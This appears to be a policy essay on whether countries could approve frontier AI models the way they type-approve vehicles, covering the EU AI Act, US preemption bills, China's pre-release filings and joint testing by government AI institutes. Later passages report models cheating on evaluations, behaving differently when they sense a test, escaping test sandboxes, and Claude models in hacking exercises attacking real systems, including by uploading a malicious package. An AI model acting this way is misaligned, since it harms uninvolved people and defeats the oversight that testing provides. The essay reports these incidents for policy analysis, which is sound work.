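| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and exams |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

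In December 2026, the AI Office can enforce the duties on models, but most duties on deployers do not apply for another year.

### What member states may still decide

EU vehicle law lets member states regulate road use within the limits of EU trade rules. The AI Act starts from the opposite position. Its first recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". A government that banned AI from marking exams could argue that schools are a national matter, but its legal case would be weaker than that of a city that bans diesel cars.

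The Act leaves some uses to national choice, including police use of live facial recognition. The software compares faces in a camera feed with a list of wanted people. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5 allows police to use it in public places only when strictly necessary to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

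Even these uses are illegal unless the country has passed a law allowing them. It can allow all, some or none of them, and it can set stricter conditions than the Act does. The ban covers only the use of the software, while most other bans in Article 5 also cover sale. A company can therefore sell the same system to police forces in two countries even if only one force may use it.

Several countries have recently made this choice:

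- **Sweden** has allowed it since 1 July 2026. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), the published statute, secrecy can delay telling people that the police looked for them. If it still prevents this after 18 months, there is a final decision on whether to tell them. Police planned to start in Malmö in the autumn and hoped to catch contract killers, according to Gräsberg (2026), in *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*. The Swedish bar association had objected to letting prosecutors authorise its use.
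- **Italy** had switched its system on by 1 October, as McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, reported. Opposition parties had protested outside the prime minister's office in Rome under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", according to Eunews (2026).
- **Germany's** parliament backed live recognition for the federal police, but too few members were present for the vote to count. It had to wait until after the summer to confirm the result, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

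EU countries cannot be more permissive than the AI Act. *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*, by ECNL, a group that campaigns for civic freedoms, argues that Hungary broke this rule by allowing live biometric recognition for minor offences, which could deter people from joining protests. The 1968 traffic convention, by contrast, does not cap the speed limits that countries can set.

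The Act also lets countries protect workers more strongly than it does, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*. Italy has done so in one of its new decrees, which makes a dismissal by an automated system void, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. An employer in Milan can buy the same personnel software as one in Munich, but cannot validly let it dismiss somebody.

### When a compliant system still looks dangerous

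The 1958 Agreement provides no emergency ban on a product that passes every test but proves dangerous, while the AI Act has a procedure for such cases. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights can order the company to remove the danger, even if the system complies with the Act. The country must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then consults the country and the company, decides whether the measure is justified and can propose a different one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 82*.

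This arrangement seems better than the one in vehicle law. The country can act first, and an institution that did not approve the product makes the final decision. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a government worried about a frontier model itself has to go to the AI Office. Presumably it also has to do so for a chatbot that the Office alone supervises. Few compliant high-risk systems will exist to dispute before the rules for them apply in December 2027.

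Vehicles stay almost entirely outside the Act, since authorities such as RDW already approve them. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to a car's driving software. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, as its full title shows (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024). The Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments treat industrial machinery the same way.

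The exemption covers the system in the car but not a general-purpose model inside that system. If a carmaker used a frontier model to drive, the AI Office would presumably supervise the model and RDW would approve the driving.

### The American argument over who regulates development

American politicians are debating whether the federal government should regulate how companies develop AI models and leave the states to regulate how people use them. This division would resemble the one between federal vehicle standards and state traffic law.

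The first attempts in Congress were cruder. In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, and that an attempt to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill also failed. It also cites a count of 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how companies develop or deploy AI.

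On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order exempted laws on child safety, the location of data centres and states' own purchasing, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commerce Department then singled out laws in Colorado, California and New York for scrutiny. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress to override them.

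In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy ..." (quoted in National Law Review). States would keep their general laws against fraud and for protecting children and consumers. But they would not have full control over AI use, because the White House also wanted to stop them from unduly burdening Americans' use of AI.

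The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, separates the model from its use more clearly. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would leave alone state laws on how people deploy, distribute or use AI after release.

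The argument for this split is that a company trains a model once and sells it in fifty states, so fifty sets of training rules would be as awkward as fifty standards for brakes. People can reasonably disagree about AI in hiring, and a state can regulate an employer within its borders without affecting anyone else's model. Supporters disagree about what the federal government should put in place of state law. One supporter's proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would rely on the common law to compensate people for harm.

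Critics objected to the draft for different reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, reports that some House Democrats said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks, and that Anthropic wanted courts to read its ban on state laws narrowly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suspects that the largest companies want looser rules as well as clear ones.

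The most serious objection is that Congress might remove state rules without writing federal ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually replaced them with federal rules. In vehicle law, a state loses control of an aspect of a car's performance only once a federal standard covers it. The 2025 proposal had no such standard. The June draft is less vulnerable to this criticism because it would also require the most powerful labs to open up their models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

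It is also hard to say where development ends. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that most state AI laws would survive the June draft because they regulate systems and services, such as chatbots and automated decision tools, rather than models.

California's SB 53 is harder to place because it could end up on both sides of the line between rules on the model and rules on its use. Since January 2026 it has required large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. California could call its reporting requirement a rule on deployment, because the report is due when the company releases the model. But the plan for limiting risks also applies while the company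 is still building the model, and the June draft would probably override that part.

A Senate draft reported in September would let federal officials go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. If officials could block models before release, the United States would control AI models more tightly than cars, which makers certify themselves. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so California's law still applies.

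The Institute for Law & AI expects that no single bill will settle how Congress and the states divide control of AI. It argues that Congress should override narrow groups of state laws over several years, as problems appear, because the United States has always divided control of important new technologies this way. In car safety, for example, the Supreme Court was still working out how far federal seat-belt rules limited state lawsuits in 2011, decades after the first federal standards.

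### China approves models before release

China already requires companies to clear some generative AI models with the authorities before offering them to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model themselves and can delay its release, so filing works much like approval.

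To test the model under a 2024 technical standard, the company asks it at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids every difficult subject.

In China, a company that builds an app on a model that has already been filed only has to register the app with a local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 filed services and 105 registered apps. The measures do not cover models that companies use only internally. Chinese law thus separates examining a model from checking the products built on it, which is close to what advocates of international approval want.

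But other countries would have little reason to accept a Chinese approval. The standard checks for discrimination and privacy violations, but also content that offends "core socialist values". China would be equally unlikely to accept a foreign approval that did not cover political content. An international approval would have to leave such matters to each country and cover only dangers that governments agree on.

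### Blocking a particular product

Governments have also acted against individual AI products, mostly under laws on data protection, online content or security that predate the current models.

| Country and date | Product | Grounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, March 2023 | ChatGPT | No legal basis for using personal data in training, a data leak, no age check | Service back after four weeks, with privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check |
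| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's chatbot | Inadequate answers about personal data, including a claim that EU law did not apply | Order to stop processing Italians' data, and an investigation |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek | Security risk | Ban on government devices |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek's app | Handling of personal data | No new downloads until late April |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | Grok | Sexual images of real people made without consent | Blocks lifted within about three weeks, after promises of safeguards |

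Australia's ban is a rule on use because it restricts one group and leaves everyone else free to use the chatbot. South Korea refused the app only to new users. Italy and the three Southeast Asian countries each tried to keep a product from everyone in the country. By the Court of Justice's reasoning in the motorcycle trailer case, such a measure shuts the product out of the market, whatever the government calls it.

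When these governments blocked an AI service, the model behind it remained available. Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, kept working in Italy while ChatGPT was blocked. DeepSeek had published its model for anyone to download, so an Italian company could run it on its own computers without sending data to China. None of the governments had tested the model and found it too dangerous to release. Italy objected to how companies handled data, and the Southeast Asian governments objected to missing safeguards on images. The companies could fix the data problems without changing the model, and could at least reduce the image problems with filters.

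The blocks on Grok worked most like the safeguard measures in vehicle law, because they ended once the company promised a remedy. X, the social network on which Grok runs, began blocking some image requests only in countries where the images were illegal. One product can therefore follow different national rules, as Tesla's speed offset could have.

The EU's new ban on such images covers both the product and its use in one provision. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make them, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make them. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU sets the rules for both sale and use, so member states decide neither.

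Italy's data protection authority could still act against a chatbot today, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in place. But it would have less freedom to act against OpenAI than it did in 2023. OpenAI has since established its European base in Dublin, so Ireland's authority now leads on its compliance with EU privacy law. Other countries can act alone only in urgent cases and for a limited time.

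No treaty requires a state to accept another state's approval of a model. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, commits its parties to managing the risks of AI but doesn't require them to recognise one another's decisions. The EU has no national approvals of models to recognise, since the AI Office supervises models for all 27 countries. Elsewhere, each government can block or admit a model without considering other governments' findings.

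## Could countries recognise each other's tests of frontier models?

Countries can accept each other's headlamp approvals because they share a written standard and a test that gives much the same result in any competent laboratory. An authority is responsible for each testing body, and the headlamps on sale match the one that passed. Officials can also buy a headlamp and check it, or ask the foreign authority for its approval file. A treaty on frontier models would need an equivalent of each of these arrangements, and as of late 2026 governments have only parts of some of them.

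### What would the certificate cover?

An authority could certify a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Weights are convenient to certify because they are a file, which can be checked for changes more exactly than a car can. The authority can record a digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone with a copy can later check that no number has changed.

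But people never use the weights alone. A company runs them with particular settings and usually adds instructions and filters. Different hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes. One host might compress the model to save money, or limit how much text it can read at once. Capabilities also depend on how long the model may reason before it answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which does better on many tasks when it has more time. An examiner who gave the model a minute to reason could miss capabilities that appear when a customer gives it an hour.

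The authority could instead certify the whole system, including the filters, instructions and tools. That is closer to what people use, and it lets the examiner test the safeguards. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. An examiner needs both, because safeguards sometimes fail and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters.

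The drawback is that the system keeps changing. Developers adjust filters when somebody finds a way around them. A law firm may fine-tune the model, training it further on the firm's own examples so that it writes better contracts, and this can also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Another customer may connect it to a web browser or laboratory equipment, which lets it do things it could only describe when the examiner tested it.

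Vehicle law can cope with changes to an approved product because engineers can tell which changes call for new tests. They know, for example, that new seat fabric will not affect the brakes. Nobody can be as confident that fine-tuning a model on legal contracts has not changed its answers about pathogens unless they test it again.

A workable rule might be to rerun a set of automated tests after every change, and to repeat the full examination when a score changes or after a fixed number of months. The certificate would also have to specify which changes by a deployer cancel it. Otherwise a developer in California could lose its approval because a customer in Lyon changed the model, or the customer could keep relying on the approval of a version it no longer uses.

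### Certifying the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer, which avoids having to define a type. They ask what counts as a new model when developers build one by fine-tuning, combining and adding software to others, and they doubt that any legal definition would stay useful for long. Their illustrative text would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. These companies might have to report regularly whether they had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they were training, storing or running. Between those reports, they might also have to report any major decision likely to add serious risk, whether or not they called the result a new model.

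They also point out that some dangers have little to do with any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. A test of the finished product would catch neither problem. A rule based on the computing used in training can also miss capable models. The final version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. OpenAI's o1-mini, released around the same time, almost certainly fell below that line, although it was better at coding than many larger models.

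American regulators supervise many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. The comparison with banks suits models that a company runs on its own servers. A model whose weights anyone can download is more like the pill, since the developer has little control over it after release.

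One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that bank regulators and courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that only a handful of companies could plausibly be at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to small companies.

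A certificate for a company is also hard for other countries to recognise, as is the safety case for a driverless car. Officials in Japan, for example, cannot easily judge whether a company in San Francisco vets its staff properly. But a certificate for AI could cover both the company and the model, as vehicle approval covers both the factory and the car. It could state that a named developer had adequate controls and that a named version had passed certain tests on a certain date.

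The two parts would go out of date at different speeds. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommended basing certificates on lasting governance criteria and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changed. Its example of a lasting criterion was ethics training for developers, which seems a weak basis for letting a product into forty countries. Controls on who can copy the model's weights would be a better basis.

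### Would two laboratories get the same result?

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) reports their scores.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
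| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams' maths results differed because they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software picked out the final answer differently. They found this by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together.

The gap in reading comprehension arose because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step. Nobody had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. With a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore.

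By the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes had learned to agree on a common baseline before varying anything. In the cybersecurity part, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two models hacking puzzles and then changed one condition at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool significantly affected overall success. Without the tool for running Python code, the models mostly ran Python from the command line instead, which took much more computation.

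This is encouraging, but the models solved only about a tenth of the harder puzzles, so their scores had little room to fall. Results also varied between attempts. On 45 of the 79 easier puzzles, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Testers can handle this by repeating each puzzle, and the uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts.

Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the British institute's summary of the same work, identifies it as Model F. This discrepancy hardly matters in a research exercise, but it would matter in a certificate, because an official in a third country would have only the paperwork to rely on.

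Behaviour is harder to mark than puzzles. The other part of the exercise tested whether models would commit fraud or leak private information when they could use simulated tools such as email. Human reviewers and two AI judges marked the results in several languages. The AI judges disagreed with the humans about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Singapore and South Korea followed up in 2026 with a joint test of how models handle private data in routine work. Singapore AISI (2026) noted that people may hold different opinions about a task and its context. Whether an assistant may pass on a colleague's phone number, for example, depends partly on local custom, so that question probably belongs in national rules on use.

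A fixed test procedure makes results match, but it can also make them misleading. The network's guidance recommends scoring answers in the same way but accepts that prompts may need to differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do. Under the 1958 Agreement, the authority tests the version of a product that is likely to perform worst. For dangerous abilities, the worst case is the model at its most capable, and bringing out those abilities takes skill. If a team in Seoul shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, other competent teams should be able to confirm it, but if the team finds that the model can't help, a better team might still get it to. Countries could therefore reasonably accept one another's findings that a model has a dangerous ability before they accept findings that it lacks one.

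Publishing the test can also make its results unreliable, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability they measure. Car tests avoid this problem because a carmaker that has read the braking test in a UN Regulation still has to build a car that can stop. The network's guidance therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private, and questions about weapons would have to be secret anyway. Governments could publish the method and share the questions only among their testers, but a country outside that group would be accepting a test it could not read.

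A model may also cheat on the test. Models have searched for answers online or disabled the checks meant to catch their errors, and METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Models may also behave differently when something in the task suggests an evaluation, and they may detect this without mentioning it. Realistic tasks reduce this risk, and testers can read transcripts for signs of it, but there is no standard way to measure how much this behaviour has distorted a score.

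### Who would run the tests?

The government institutes are the obvious candidates to recognise each other's tests. Ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United States, formed their network in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025, according to a UK government press release, the members made Britain the coordinator and dropped "safety" from the network's name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

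Few members of the network test on equal terms. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's documented role in the three joint exercises the network has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise and checked the answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran those tasks and designed the scoring. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as running a model in any exercise, although the records do not show whether they wanted to. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, did not take part in the third exercise.

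Relying on other countries' tests is not in itself a reason to reject recognition. Many countries in the vehicle treaty have never tested a headlamp, but they can buy one in a shop and send it to any laboratory. To check a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a country needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer may know who is running the test. Adan and colleagues want every participant in joint tests to have direct access to the models and to lead at least part of the work. That would help, though a small institute would also need staff and computing power after the joint tests ended. Models with downloadable weights are easier to check because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests.

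The network does not accredit anyone. Its July 2026 guidance advises outside testers on running automated tests of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and it only partly applies to models acting as agents. A safety approval would depend mainly on these areas, which the members may cover later. In February, NIST (2026), the American institute's parent agency, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

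Private organisations such as METR do much of the outside testing, on terms negotiated with the developers. METR signed a confidentiality agreement for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Carmakers also pay their testing bodies, but a public authority appoints those bodies and is responsible for them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, with government authorising private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, which are needed because developers that can choose their certifier, like carmakers, have a reason to look for a lenient one.

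Countries would find it harder to exchange files on frontier models than on headlamps. A developer may be willing to share some confidential material with a reviewer. When METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it saw material that the public did not. It later published its original and updated reviews and explained the differences. A foreign authority that relied on the certificate would also want the confidential material, and the developer would worry about it reaching rivals and spies. The United States is very unlikely to send China the full file on a new American model, as the vehicle treaty would require for a headlamp.

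### Proposals for an international system

The most developed proposal avoids sending those files abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country would supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's laws met common standards and that its regulator could enforce them. Under one version, a country would have to license large training runs, the companies behind them and the data centres they use. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

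Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. They might have to adopt these restrictions to keep their own certificates. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change the rules.

Trager and colleagues borrowed much of this from aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines. American regulators also make their own assessments and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Countries keep the right to act alone in an emergency. Britain did so in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed.

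The aviation model addresses a weakness of the 1958 Agreement, which has no international body to inspect approval authorities. Audits of the Italian and German authorities before the diesel scandal might have revealed sooner that they were reluctant to punish their own manufacturers. But a good regulator can still approve a bad AI model, so a country's certificate would not replace the test results.

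The import ban has become harder to enforce because so many people now use AI at work. Customs officers would have to ask whether anyone in a supply chain had used a chatbot. A ban on the AI services themselves would be narrower, though Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than goods. A bigger difficulty is that most countries could not refuse to certify the United States without losing access to many of the best models. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the most advanced countries more influence on the governing board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that they agree to join. This would probably also make the organisation less likely to refuse them a certificate.

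A treaty closer to type approval would have a public authority examine each model before release. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell considered whether the American system for approving medicines would suit frontier models, and concluded that simply copying it would work badly. The product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms, the harms may spread beyond the user, and many companies share in making and adapting a system. They thought better testing and experience with other kinds of AI rules could reduce some of these difficulties.

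One reply is that an approval could cover only a few severe dangers on which governments largely agree, such as help with biological weapons. China already examines many chatbots before release, so the administrative work is feasible. But such an approval would leave out most of what worries the public about AI, and a government would have to explain that an internationally approved model could still give terrible medical advice.

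UNECE, which hosts the vehicle forums, also has a working party on regulatory cooperation, WP.6. In 2024 WP.6 drew up a voluntary template for arrangements on products with embedded AI. Interested governments can use it to agree on common objectives, standards, ways to show compliance and market surveillance. The template suits products such as lifts and toys, which have a known purpose and an existing safety regulator. It would cover a general-purpose model mainly as a component, much as EU law treats a model inside a car.

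### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

Outsiders now see more of what happens inside the leading developers than they did a year ago. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions.

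In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks, which is also the kind of supervision Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements it made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are better than the ones METR had in June. But a developer can presumably choose its evaluators and end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

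The assessors also have no common pass mark. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. An approval authority instead decides whether a product meets requirements set by someone other than its maker.

The American government has begun to ask for auditors as well. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

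The administration may also be deciding which models are released. The American advocacy group ARI (2026), which wants more AI regulation, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the United States already has a form of pre-release approval, but other countries could not recognise it because nobody outside the administration can tell what criteria a released model has met.

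The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is the closest thing to an international agreement on testing. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

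Neither the accord nor the Paris Call obliges a government to accept anyone else's findings. The promise of shared alerts could still be useful, because warnings about dangerous models are the findings other countries can most easily check. The signatories could turn their promise into a duty to warn one another, like the one in the vehicle treaty, without first agreeing on what a safe model is.

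## Would approval plus national use rules contain frontier AI risks?

Even if governments trusted one another's tests of frontier models, letting each country admit approved models and set its own rules on their use might not contain the risks. This approach works for cars partly because a crash happens in the country that set the speed limit. But an AI model can do damage in a country where nobody sold it, and sometimes before anyone has sold it anywhere.

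### Harm that stays where the use is

If a school in Lisbon lets a model mark exams and the marks are unfair, the harm falls on pupils in Lisbon. Their parents can complain, inspectors can compare the marks with a teacher's, and the Portuguese government can tell schools to stop without help from the authority that approved the model. The same is true when police use facial recognition or a hospital lets a chatbot advise patients. Countries disagree about these uses for reasons that testing could not settle, and a country that regulates one badly mostly harms its own people.

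A rule on use still depends on somebody noticing the harm. A model that marks down essays written in a regional dialect could do so for years if no school checks. The rule also has to reach whoever offers the service. When a patient at home asks a foreign chatbot about a rash, the government has no hospital to instruct and must deal with the company, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did when they blocked Grok. Governments can usually do this with some effort.

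### Harm that crosses a border

A hacker in one country can use a model to break into a hospital's computers in another. The hospital's government has surely banned this already, but its police may not be able to reach the hacker.

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The company could step in because it runs its models on its own servers and can watch for abuse, though we cannot tell from its reports how much abuse it missed. A government that wants this kind of protection has to require it of the developer as a condition of approval,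 because a rule for users would not produce it.

A country that refused every foreign model would still be open to attack by people using those models elsewhere, so recognising foreign approvals neither creates this exposure nor removes it. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country that declines a rule on headlamps puts mainly its own drivers at risk, but if a country declined a rule to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons, a resulting disease could spread to every other country. The freedom to opt out makes the vehicle treaty easy to join, but in a treaty on AI models it would leave other countries at risk.

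Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, withdrawing approval does not delete the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. National rules on use still have some effect, since a country can forbid its hospitals to use the model. But for dangers that cross borders, the last useful decision is whether to allow the release, and the country where the developer publishes the model makes that decision for everyone.

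### Harm before anyone can buy the model

In 2026 several models under test got into real computer systems. Anthropic examined four of these cases in September. In each, one of its Claude models had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target as part of a hacking exercise. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which an outside company had built, left the connection open.

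Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company as real and attacked it anyway, because it had the same name as the fictional target.

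In another case, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations and stopped after concluding that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. Rules on deployers could not have covered this model because it had no deployers. An approval authority would not have examined it either, because nobody was offering it for sale.

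The damage was limited. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four cases. But the people whose systems the models entered were not customers, and no rules their governments set on use would have protected them.

Exercises like these would also be a large part of an approval authority's work. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, and governments can lose control of a test too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran and reported on 4 August. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had disclosed in July that several of its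 models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

If forty governments each ran such tests, there would be forty environments to secure against a model escaping. This is a good reason to test once and share the result. Vehicle regulators never needed this reason to share test results, because the parts they test can't escape.

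Someone who steals a model's weights does not need approval to use them either. An authority could check a developer's security before approving a model, but under the vehicle treaty, factory checks apply only to products submitted for approval. Under a similar rule, a developer could avoid a check by keeping its most capable model for its own researchers and never submitting it, even though that model might be the one most worth stealing.

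### One model in three countries

Suppose country A approves a model in January, and countries B and C recognise the approval. In March researchers in C find that the model recommends the wrong insulin dose when patients write in C's language. They also find a prompt that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to help people attack waterworks' control systems.

C can deal with the insulin problem by itself. That same day, it can forbid hospitals to use the model for dosing and tell the developer why. B may not need to do anything, because people there speak another language.

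The waterworks are harder to protect. If the model breaches the common rule, the vehicle treaty would let C ban it at once, but attackers could keep using it from B. B could ban it too, but the treaty would not require B to do so. A would have three months to get the fault corrected or withdraw the approval, and up to six if no other country objected.

C would be worse off if the model had passed every test in the rule, because the treaty's emergency ban covers only products that break the rules. C would have to persuade four-fifths of the voting countries to change the rule and then wait six months for objections. It could also stop applying the rule, which takes a year's notice. Leaving the whole treaty also takes a year. If C banned the model anyway, A could ask for arbitration, and the two countries would have three months to agree on an arbitrator before either could ask the UN Secretary-General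 to choose one.

Frontier developers work much faster than this. In January 2026 Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6. By September it had moved on to Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, or about one new model every two months. These models do not all replace one another, but each would need its own examination.

| Remedy | Time under the vehicle treaty | New models from one such developer |
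|---|---|---|
| C bans a model that breaks the rule | None | 0 |
| A gets the fault corrected or withdraws the approval | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 3 |
| The countries change the rule | At least 6 months after the vote | 3 or more |
| C stops applying the rule | 12 months | 6 |

The later models may have the same fault, so A could withdraw an approval that hardly anyone still relies on while the newest product still had the fault.

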